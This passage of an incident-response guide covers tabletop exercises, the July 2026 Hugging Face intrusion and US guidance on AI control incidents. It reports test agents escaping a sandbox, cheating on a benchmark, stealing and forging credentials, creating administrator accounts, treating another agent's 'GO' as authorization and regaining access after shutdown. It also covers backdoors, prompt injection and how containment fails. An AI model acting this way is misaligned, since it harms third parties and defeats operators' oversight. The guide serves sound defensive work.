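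Revoking a key loses a different kind of evidence. The holder will notice, and may delete whatever they left behind or never come back. Deleting the key outright may also erase the record of when it was last used. At T+75, the facilitator asks the team whether to revoke both keys, one or neither, and what to save beforehand.

The simplest plan, stopping Harbor and revoking its credential as soon as the action log arrives at 08:25, would stop Harbor's edits but leave a second key working. At that point the team knows about only one key, and has no reason to suspect the other because nobody has looked at the API log yet. They would record the incident as contained while someone else could still read and change every hotel's records.

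Ferncliff could also leave the second key active and watch for its holder to return, but the holder needs only one request to do serious damage. A bank with a night shift of analysts might try this, but Ferncliff has only six people in the room, and one of them should be phoning hotels. Ferncliff would also learn less than it might expect, because the API log already contains the time and address of the export. If the API also logs refused requests, a later attempt with the revoked key would still be recorded.

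A better plan for Ferncliff would begin at 08:25 by revoking Harbor's edit access to records while leaving its software running. Harbor could keep drafting replies, and support staff could make the routine changes by hand for a morning. If Ferncliff can't revoke that access while Harbor keeps running, the team should copy what it can in a few minutes and then stop Harbor. Someone should also request the API log at 08:25. The head of engineering waits until T+60, but nothing in the scenario prevents an earlier request.

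When the team finds the second key at about 09:30, one engineer can copy the API log, the details of both keys and the login history of the contractor's account, which might take ten minutes. The team should then disable the contractor's account before changing either key, because whoever controls the account could create a third. The team can revoke the second key next. Harbor doesn't use it, so this should break nothing, as long as the engineer checks the identifiers to avoid revoking the wrong "Harbor" key. The team should replace the production key last, because Harbor will stop working until it has the new one. Where the system allows it, the team should disable keys rather than delete them.

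This plan gives a possible thief ten more minutes to use the key behind the export. By 09:30 the key has already been usable for at least eight hours and twenty minutes since the export, so the delay adds at most 2% to that time. If the API log showed an export from five minutes ago, the delay would matter more, and the team should revoke the key first and accept the loss of evidence.

Revoking a key may not end its use immediately. *Credential exposure drill*, a guide to a tabletop exercise, warns that replacing a token doesn't always disable a copy stored in another system, and that disabling a user doesn't always end sessions already open. After revoking the key, Ferncliff's team would have to try it and check that the API refuses it.

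The last inject comes from the CEO, who asks at T+90 whether every hotel's guest records are now outside the company. The API log shows that the records went to an unfamiliar address, but not who was using it. Unless a colleague admits to running the export, Ferncliff should prepare as if the answer were yes. That includes correcting what it told the hotels an hour earlier, when it knew only about changed dates. Synergetic Solutions also asks in its scoring questions whether the team called a lawyer, or decided not to, when it first suspected unauthorized access. Here, that would be at T+60, half an hour before the CEO's question.

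### When the agents come from outside

Ferncliff owns Harbor and can switch it off, but in Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), a twenty-two-person agency called Copperleaf Digital has to deal with agents that belong to someone else. Copperleaf hosts twelve clients' websites on one shared platform. Each site has a scratchpad for contributors' working notes and a citation tool that fetches the title and a short summary of any page a contributor links to.

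The first sign is an alert about hosting costs. Visitors are reading hundreds of pages a minute on a trade association's site. The platform engineer posts "bots again" and goes back to other work. Then a colleague remembers that a rival agency recently pitched to the same client, and the team decides that the rival is copying the site's content. The engineer drafts a rule to block any visitor whose browser description contains an unusual fragment found in this traffic.

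The block works for eleven minutes. Then the traffic returns at the same pace, now with ordinary browser descriptions and from what look like home internet connections in several countries. It also has a new target, the citation tool and its settings pages. Because of the block, the team has lost its best way of recognising the visitors. The rival-agency theory was based on little more than a coincidence of timing.

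Meanwhile, a weekly review finds changes made two days earlier on the site of another client, a library cooperative. A contributor account that nobody remembers approving had added an unknown address to the citation tool's allowed sources and raised the tool's limit so that it fetched whole pages instead of summaries.

The citation tool matters because it runs inside Copperleaf's network. An outsider who requests an internal page directly gets nothing. If the outsider asks the tool to fetch the page, the request comes from a trusted machine, and the tool may pass the page on. This is the confused deputy problem again, with ordinary software as the deputy.

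Something similar had happened to a real organisation. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes a report that the charity behind Wikipedia released on 5 October, two weeks before the scenario's date. Wikimedia found that OpenAI agents had made potentially malicious edits intended to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other services. Agents also tried and failed to use a public note-taking tool the same way. Synergetic Solutions may well have based the scenario on this incident. But unlike Wikimedia, which could name a likely operator, Copperleaf can't tell whether it faces one operator, several, or software that nobody is steering.

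That leaves no single account to disable. Closing the suspicious contributor account is worthwhile, but the altered settings would remain and the anonymous visitors would keep arriving. An unknown account has also filled another client's scratchpad with numbered steps for getting internal pages out through the tool, including what to try if something blocks the first attempt. Deleting these notes would remove the best evidence of what the agents are trying to do, and it may not stop them. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an agent on a German programming wiki this year reacted to moderators' deletions by telling the others where to find a backup page. Copperleaf would do better to copy the notes and hide them from the public.

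Copperleaf does control the citation tool. The engineer wants to switch it off on all twelve sites, but the incident response plan gives that decision to a contractor who works two days a week and isn't available. The founder is in a sales meeting with their phone off, and three clients need the tool to launch new sections that week. In *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, Kramarz (2026) advises companies to name owners and decision authorities in their plans. Copperleaf did that but is still stuck because it didn't name a deputy. The engineer might avoid the argument over switching the tool off by blocking its access to internal addresses and restoring the cooperative's old settings. Editors could then go on citing public web pages.

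Kramarz also observes that most public attacks by agents so far have been loud and have relied on volume, and expects them to become quieter as people train or instruct agents to stay hidden. Copperleaf's team already has to deal with both loud and quiet activity. The crawling was loud enough to trigger an alert on Wednesday morning, but the settings change on Monday was a single edit that somebody noticed only because of a routine review.

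At the end, the library cooperative's director asks whether the members' names, home addresses and membership dues left through the tool, and wants a yes or no before a board meeting the next morning. The tool's log shows two successful fetches of the URL that serves the member directory, but it doesn't record what came back. Either fetch might have returned the whole directory or only a login page.

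The engineer could narrow this down by fetching the same address through a test copy of the tool with the altered settings. The directory's server may also have logged how much data it sent each time. A directory of several thousand people would be far larger than a login page, which takes a few kilobytes. If those checks don't settle it, the founder can't honestly answer yes or no. The founder would have to write that someone used the tool to reach the directory's address twice, that Copperleaf doesn't know what the address returned, and that the board should plan as if the directory got out.

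## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a test of responders' assumptions

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, faced a real version of Copperleaf's problem in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first public account, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's production systems. The staff did not know which model the agent ran on or who operated it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agent ran on OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. During the tests, the models had left their isolated environment and reached the internet.

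Both companies later published detailed accounts, so it is possible to compare what responders believed on a given day with what was true.

### How two investigations became one

Published accounts disagree about the dates, mostly because they count from different events. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a story from The Register, dates the start of the attack to 11 July, while Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the incident closely, dates it to 8 July. According to the technical timeline in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions, dated from 02:28 UTC on 9 July (still the evening of 8 July in California) to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents worked at first from another company's servers and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, which fits a break-in on 11 July.

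Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' last recovered action was on the Monday, so the team probably cut them off that day. The dates below come from statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI, including OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
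| 5 July | | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in over a weekend and spread through several clusters | |
| 13–15 July | Staff detect and contain the intrusion | Agents turn to OpenAI's own research network |
| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion, having reported it to law enforcement | |
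| 17 July | | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | A new alert starts an investigation; staff begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connect the two incidents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |

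The companies were therefore in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and nobody there seems to have considered that it might be the source. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights how OpenAI found out. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face also said that its investigation had found the hostname of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just traced to its own agents.

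OpenAI wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI acknowledged in its later report that nothing in that alert pointed to Hugging Face. Connecting the alert to the intrusion at Hugging Face took evidence from both companies.

If Hugging Face's staff had found the hostname by 17 July, a more open conversation might have saved three days. But they would have had reason to be careful, because a company's hostname in an intruder's files could just as well mean that the company was another victim. A facilitator could turn this into a good inject, in which a customer phones to ask whether its data is safe just after the team has found that customer's name in the evidence.

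### What the agents were after

In its disclosure, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an attacker running a campaign, and suggested that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into dropping its safeguards or used an open-weight model without safeguards. Both explanations require someone who wanted to break in, but the intrusion came from a developer testing its own models. Reporting it to law enforcement was still reasonable, because stolen credentials and hidden command channels are what a criminal would leave behind.

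The staff were right that they were dealing with software. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* lists the signs, taken from Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed expert moves with malformed commands, and filled activity logs with incoherent text. But a criminal's agents might leave the same signs, so these could not show who had sent the agents, or whether anyone had.

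Hugging Face's staff may have mistaken code left over from a test for an attempt to mislead them. The company wrote on 16 July that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity". The post-mortem later described harmless code from hacking puzzles, which the agents had scattered around the network and which closely resembled rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). This code may have been the "decoy activity". Whenever staff couldn't tell whether such code was harmless, they rebuilt the machine, and they ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure.

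OpenAI says the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most agents had already obtained the right answer to their task by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face, although OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check and what they were looking for could not raise their scores.

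Investigators who started from what a thief might want would not have guessed that the agents were working on a benchmark test, but the files they reached were a clue. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content among them was solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, in five datasets. A team that asked what task would make those files useful might have thought of a benchmark test. Hugging Face has since addressed the agents' goal in a partly joking note in its public security file, which tells AI agents that CyberGym is freely available elsewhere and that they don't need to hack the company to get it.

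OpenAI had told its agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face, so the break-in was an uninstructed action. There is some dispute about this. *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, from the training company SANS Institute, describes a panel on 28 July at which Ciaran Martin argued that the model had not gone rogue. In his view, it did what it was told and should not have been able to, so the failure was one of testing and containment. His point about containment holds either way, but evidence OpenAI published a month later makes it hard to accept that the model did what it was told. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task was to exploit the test target and not Hugging Face, and wrote: "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Some other agents refused to take part at all.

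OpenAI has an interest in how people read its models' motives, but Hugging Face's separate evidence about what the agents took supports OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, also reviewed the models' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. Their review concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes. Outsiders rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May and June, although much of what it admits is unflattering.

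This behaviour has also occurred in other tests. OpenAI has found that its models accessed a few outside accounts during other evaluations. It also says that all current frontier models sometimes find unintended ways to score well, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's work on cheating in evaluations. By 31 July, Willison had also written about an "embarrassing cyber incident" at Anthropic.

### Whose names were in the logs

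The agents posed as real users on Hugging Face's platform. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Once inside, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's machines and services, so their later actions appeared under the names of those machines and services. Much of their traffic came through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. They also kept files in somebody's account on another company's storage service.

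A responder checking the account names would have found Hugging Face users, Hugging Face software and a Modal customer, all of them careless at worst. The Modal customer would have looked especially suspicious because the attack came from its application. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered many of the agents' records from that application, and it could decrypt most of the hidden commands. Without those records, its staff would have known much less about what the agents had been doing.

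Somebody at the public debrief asked whether the models had created their own credentials or stolen them, and was told that they had stolen them. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also forged at least one token using Hugging Face's signing material. On OpenAI's own systems, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Replacing every stolen key would not have removed those accounts. Ferncliff's team faces a smaller version of the same problem when it finds a second key named "Harbor".

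The stolen credentials eventually helped with attribution too. The same keys appeared in both companies' investigations, which would have been unlikely if the incidents were unrelated, but neither company could see the match without the other's list.

Tracing the activity to OpenAI identifies the operator, but not which agent acted or what prompted it. METR and Redwood Research describe roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and many of OpenAI's research workloads used one shared credential for the internal service where agents left each other messages. After the agent that had worried about unauthorized harm paused, another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and continued, although no person had approved anything. To determine who directed that action, an investigator would need the messages and the agent's reasoning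 as well as the access logs.

### Who could stop the agents

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but could not turn them off. It closed the flaws they had used, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, and the last recovered action dates from 13 July. By the standards of an ordinary incident plan, this was successful containment, but the agents were still running. From 13 to 19 July they worked on OpenAI's research network and gained full administrator access to a cluster there.

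OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and some of its staff had seen reasons to. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board or what it implied.

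On 5 July, staff began the usual response to a compromised server. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over two days, blocked the flaw. This can discourage a human intruder, who may move on to an easier target. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. The repair had closed one route, but the agents still faced impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to look for others.

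Turning the agents off also took longer than disabling an account. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the evaluation entirely the next day. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another saved version that staff had missed. Stopping the main model alone would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

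OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to stop, whereas on 27 June the run continued. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered average about 160 an hour over the whole period, so the agents could take about 80 more in half an hour at that rate. They needed a little under 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrative access across several clusters, so a 30-minute limit would have been short enough if an alert had reached someone near the start.

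OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from this incident. A page also helps only if the person who gets it stops the run. The people who received the alert on 27 June investigated it and correctly identified the evaluation behind it.

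### What the defenders would change

Hugging Face's responders described their experience at a session on 23 July attended by nearly 700 security chiefs, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026). SANS Institute used a debrief by the affected company, almost certainly this session, to write a readiness check for other organisations. The check describes an autonomous attack in July 2026 that lasted four days, after which the victim rebuilt a third of its environment and struggled to get commercial models to help. It doesn't name the victim, but Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS Institute, gives the same details and identifies the company as Hugging Face.

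The company's monitoring did raise alerts during the weekend, but ranked them too low to page anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. (OpenAI's own alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Ferncliff's incident, which begins at 08:15 on a Wednesday, is generous to its players.)

SANS Institute describes an agent that worked slowly along several paths and never caused an event severe enough to page someone, but its panel called the attack loud and repetitive. Both descriptions can be right because, according to the post-mortem, two days of reconnaissance and a quiet day preceded the intense activity, which itself consisted of thousands of minor events. Hugging Face's systems process strangers' data automatically all day, so a few more odd requests from a machine did not stand out. The team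 could have noticed them only with a record of what its own automation normally did.

The defenders also said they should have had decoys, such as fake credentials that trigger an alarm when used. SANS argues that decoys work better against agents than against careful humans, because agents try so many things. OpenAI's report offers some support for this. Before sharing the 14 credentials, the agent checked that the accounts could write to Hugging Face. If one had been a decoy, that check would probably have raised an alarm on 10 July, a day before the break-in. But future agents may get better at recognising fakes, and an attacker could instruct them to be more careful.

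The problem with hosted models was harder to foresee. When Hugging Face's staff sent the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving the company. The SANS panel estimated that rebuilding the timeline took about a day, compared with three or four without AI. The team had not checked GLM-5.2 for hidden behaviour beforehand, and SANS advises others to check such models before depending on them.

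### Nine questions from a debrief

Security chiefs raised roughly 90 questions at the debrief. SANS grouped them into six concerns, such as whether a team would notice an attack and whether it could investigate one, and wrote nine questions for organisations to ask themselves. SANS wanted these questions to have concrete answers, and a team can find several of those answers by timing itself. The table paraphrases the nine questions and adds what happened in July.

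| Subject | What SANS asks | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Would a slow attack at 2 a.m. on a Saturday lead to a page within the hour? | Alerts at Hugging Face ranked too low to page anyone |
| Investigation | How long would you need to build one reliable timeline from a quarter's worth of evidence? | About a day, with AI help |
| Identity | What has a randomly chosen service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | Agents used service credentials to move between clusters |
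| Credentials | How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did you last do it? | Hugging Face replaced the affected ones, then began on the rest |
| Model access | Could you switch models at once if your provider refused your evidence? | Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 during the response |
| Agent privilege | Do the limits on your own agents actually hold? | OpenAI's did not |
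| Artifact integrity | Can you prove that nobody tampered with your software, or only that you found no sign of it? | Hugging Face verified its software packages, but for public models and datasets it reported only that it had found no sign |
| Vendor incident | Does your plan cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test? | OpenAI's test caused the break-in, but OpenAI first made contact as a customer |
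| Exercising | Have you run a tabletop exercise with two serious incidents in one week? | On 20 July OpenAI was handling a takeover of its own cluster and the link to Hugging Face |

SANS sells security training and matches each of its six concerns to its own courses, so it has a reason to find gaps that courses can fill. The questions are still fairly sound, because each has a clear basis in the incident. Several, such as the one about replacing every credential, require a drill.

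The vendor question is too narrow, because a company that listed emergency contacts at its suppliers might have had none for a customer whose agents were attacking it. The question about what to request is useful whoever caused the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for defence and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A team responding to an incident would more urgently want the agents' logs, a list of every credential they had touched, and confirmation that somebody had turned them off.

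SANS also says little about OpenAI's position. It asks whether the limits on an organisation's agents hold, but not whether anyone would realise that those agents were attacking somebody else. The Cloud Security Alliance does want companies to rehearse a rogue agent attacking a third party, as well as a model refusing to help with forensics. At the SANS panel, Lee suggested what he called a tabletop exercise, rehearsing a quieter attack with models whose safeguards are off, although running such models against real systems would be a technical attack simulation. A team could rehearse OpenAI's side without using any models. The facilitator could tell the team that a supplier has announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent, mention an odd alert from one of the team's own test systems two weeks earlier, and see whether anyone connects the two.

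## US guidance of October 2026 on incidents that nobody instructed

OpenAI's models broke out of a test in the summer of 2026, and Johnson writes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also said their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson adds that many researchers at these companies say there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent does something nobody told it to do. The agencies write "super intelligence (SI)" where most people write AI, but the practices apply to current technology, and their definition of an agent would cover the shop's support agent.

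### The ten practices and their audience

The practices follow the course of an incident, from preparation to reporting.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
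| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Much of this is ordinary security work, and the agencies refer throughout to NIST's existing framework. The first practice shows how agents add to that work. Like any software, an agent should have only the access its task requires. The agencies also want operators to discard each machine after one task, keep agents from communicating outside the intended channels, and tell each agent where its task ends. Network traffic should go through a monitored gateway, ideally to a short list of permitted addresses. Operators should look for ways an agent could keep itself running, especially by copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by running a model where nobody monitors it. They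 should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in these defences.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the practices are especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. For companies that only use such agents, the agencies write that the practices "may also apply". On 20 October, NSA (2026) went further and urged all organisations that use the technology to adopt the practices.

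A company like Ferncliff could follow some of them immediately, such as limiting Harbor's access, but it can't guard the weights of a model that belongs to its supplier. NIST wrote in November that it still had to clarify how developers, deployers and users share responsibility. In the meantime, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) has a section on dividing the work between providers and consumers of AI. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, recommends it in *Thought for the week* (2026), and finds that many organisations have tested their ordinary cyber plans but few have updated them for AI incidents.

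### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they may define the agent's task or preserve people's ability to oversee it. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company.

Implicit limits have to count, because no operator writes down everything an agent shouldn't do. Ferncliff probably never told Harbor not to edit bookings at hotels that hadn't asked it to. If only written rules counted, those edits could not have been a control incident. But implicit limits also let an operator argue afterwards about what it had meant. A facilitator can expose this problem early by asking two managers separately what the agent wasn't allowed to do.

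In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or some information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. The working definition that NIST shares with CISA's 2025 playbook fits incidents in which AI is the victim or target, as Nelson (2026) told NIST's May workshop in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

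An uninstructed action is one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so the agencies don't treat a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model (one trained to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger) as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is sensible because it helps the operator decide what to fix. The operator can respond to an injection by shutting out the attacker and removing the message. A control incident involves neither, so the operator has to look at the task, the model and the limits.

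The guidance's definition doesn't fit honest customers well. Suppose a hotel guest who means no harm asks a support agent to move a friend's booking, and the agent does it without the friend's permission. The guest is neither the operator nor an adversary, so on a literal reading the action is uninstructed, even though the guest asked for it. The NSA's press release suggests the opposite, because it describes control incidents as significant actions "outside of the user's intent", and if the guest is the user, the agent did what the user intended. The press release also mentions only actions with real-world impacts and makes no exception for attacks. A company writing its own plan should use the guidance's definition and add a line about customers.

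A near-miss is an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent's attempt to reach a forbidden website would usually qualify if a firewall blocked it. So would the discovery that the firewall had been off for a week, even if no agent had used the gap. Teams may well record the week without a firewall but ignore the blocked attempt, because it seems to prove that the defence worked. The attempt is also evidence that the agent tries such things, and it may next try a route with no firewall.

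### The same log entry in two kinds of incident

Suppose a purchasing agent's log shows that it uploaded a confidential price list to a public file-sharing site at 02:14. The operator may have asked the agent to get the list to a supplier by morning, and the agent may have used the site, against company rules, because the email system rejected the file as too large. This would be a control incident. Alternatively, the supplier's last message may have contained a hidden instruction to upload the list to that site, in which case the agencies would call the action instructed. The log entry would be identical in both cases. An article on the Cloud Security Alliance website has a similar example, in which an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data and the network records the request as successful.

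The team can often settle this case by reading what the agent read. A backdoor is harder to find. Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse unlocks a loading door at 03:10. The operator may have told it to save on cooling, and it opened the door to let in the night air. Or the company may have downloaded a model that somebody had trained to unlock doors whenever a delivery note contains a certain product code, which would look ordinary to anyone reading the note. The agent's written reasoning might not help either, since whoever trained the model could have taught it to give the innocent explanation about night air.

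The team could compare the model file with the publisher's original. A match would rule out tampering after publication, but not a backdoor that was there from the start. The team could also run the night's inputs through the model many times in a test system, with and without the delivery note. If the simulated door opens far more often with the note, the team would have good reason to examine the note closely.

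An incident can also have both kinds of cause. If the hidden line asked for one price list and the agent uploaded the whole folder, an attacker directed part of the action and nobody directed the rest. The agencies' phrase "primary cause" allows for such cases.

The team has to act before it knows what caused the upload. Whatever the cause, it can take away the agent's ability to upload files, ask the site to delete the list, and save everything the agent read that night. At the warehouse, somebody should lock the door by hand and check the stock. For now, the team should also assume that there is an attacker, which means quarantining the supplier's message and not installing the downloaded model anywhere else. If there was no attacker, the team loses a few hours and may owe the supplier an apology. Wrongly assuming that nobody instructed the agent is worse, because the team may then rewrite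 the agent's instructions, restart it and feed it the same hidden line.

A first report can state that the agent exceeded its limits and that the cause is unknown. The label can be added later, as can any warning that depends on it. The supplier's other customers would want to know about a poisoned message, and other users of the model would want to know about a backdoor, but neither group needs a warning if the cause involves only one company's cooling costs.

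### Which practices an exercise can test

The agencies ask organisations to settle their indicators, criteria and severity scores before an incident, but they list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company has to write its own. A facilitator can test a company's scale by giving five participants the same incident description and having them score it separately. If the scores range from "minor" to "critical", the scale won't help the person on call during an incident.

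Companies should also have a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. Johnson describes a related shutdown policy, which governs when a company should take a model or a test offline. The hardest test for such a policy is an event that falls between two of its scenarios. If the policy requires staff to stop any agent that reaches the internet, but only to log an agent that uses an unapproved internal service, the facilitator can announce that an agent is using an internal service that has internet access.

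The agencies ask for drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, so a discussion alone would not be enough. The team has to make a test agent break the rule to find out whether the software stops it automatically.

The guidance also recommends channels through which outsiders can report an incident. To practise this, an organiser could ask someone at another company to report to the published address that a machine has been trying passwords on their server since Friday. The message shouldn't mention AI, because a real victim may not know that AI is involved. The organiser then times how long the message takes to reach a person who can stop an agent. Its first reader will probably be someone who handles spam complaints and has no reason to connect the message with a test in another department.

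The exercise should include a separate inject on monitoring. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, citing the volume of data. Halfway through the exercise, a facilitator could reveal that the monitoring model stopped working at midnight, or that it rated the harmful action as normal. Participants then have to decide which of their earlier conclusions they still believe. To test access to evidence, the facilitator can ask someone to retrieve a specific item during the session, such as everything the agent read in the hour before the upload.

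The decision to restart suits a tabletop exercise particularly well because it depends largely on judgement. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after hearing about the risks. The facilitator could play an executive who wants an expensive training run to resume that evening. The engineers should be able to say what they changed, how they tested it and which other routes they checked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, whether or not there has been an incident. OpenAI describes full safety cases (comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk) as something to work towards, so a team could start by rehearsing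 with a page or two.

Each of the three reporting practices requires a different message. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal notification to a government body from the continuing exchange of knowledge that helps others prevent incidents. A victim first needs practical detail of the kind Hugging Face needed from OpenAI. Participants could draft all three messages in about fifteen minutes, and a team that starts with the public statement has them in the wrong order.

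### Containment step by step

The agencies ask operators to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. An operator usually has four main options, and each can leave something running.

| Step | What it stops | What it may leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | New decisions by that agent | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and requests already sent |
| Remove its tools | Actions through those tools | Code that the agent can still run, and sub-agents with their own tools |
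| Revoke its credentials | New logins with those credentials | Open sessions, other credentials the agent has found or created, and services that need no login |
| Cut network access | Traffic to and from that machine | Work on the machine itself, copies elsewhere and jobs at outside services |

When a team pauses an agent, the surrounding software stops sending the model new input and stops carrying out its tool calls. Freezing the agent without ending it preserves its working memory for investigators. But if a purchasing agent queued forty orders before the pause, the ordering system will still process them.

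Removing a tool is a form of graduated containment, since the agent can carry on with its other work. It's a weak measure if the agent can still run code, because the agent could write a few lines that send the same request as the tool. In that case the team has to revoke the credential too.

As with Ferncliff's keys, revocation may not take effect at once. Many systems exchange a long-lasting key for a token that works for a fixed time and may still work after the key is revoked. Suppose tokens last an hour and the agent got a new one ten minutes before the team revoked its key. The agent could keep working for another fifty minutes and, at three requests a minute, make 150 more requests.

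Cutting the network would stop those requests at once. If the model runs at a supplier, the cut also stops the agent from deciding anything new, because each decision requires a call to the supplier. If the model runs on the same machine, the agent can keep changing whatever is stored there. The team may also lock itself out and lose any logs the machine was sending elsewhere. The monitored gateway that the agencies recommend helps because an engineer can close the agent's route out and leave the staff's route open.

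The best order of steps depends on what the agent is doing. If files are leaving the company, the team should cut the network first. If the agent is making wrong edits in one database, revoking its access to that database may be enough for the moment. After each step, somebody should check the receiving end, such as the ordering system or the gateway's log, because the agent's own log stops when the agent does, even if its sub-agents are still running.

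### Actions that people can undo

None of these steps repairs harm that the agent has already done. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released on 1 May, is more helpful here because it advises organisations to put reversibility before efficiency. For example, a company could hold its purchasing agent's orders for half an hour before sending them to suppliers. If the team noticed the problem in time, it could cancel the forty queued orders and would not have to return the goods. An agent that manages records could mark them as deleted without erasing them.

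The May and October documents fit together fairly well. A team that can undo an action can take longer to find out who directed it. But the company can't undo the upload of the price list, because it can't make a competitor forget the prices. For actions like that, it has to rely on the limits it set beforehand. The half-hour hold that keeps other actions reversible also delays work every day, while incidents are rare, so managers will be tempted to shorten it once the agent has behaved well for a few months.

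### The complaint that victims are poorly served

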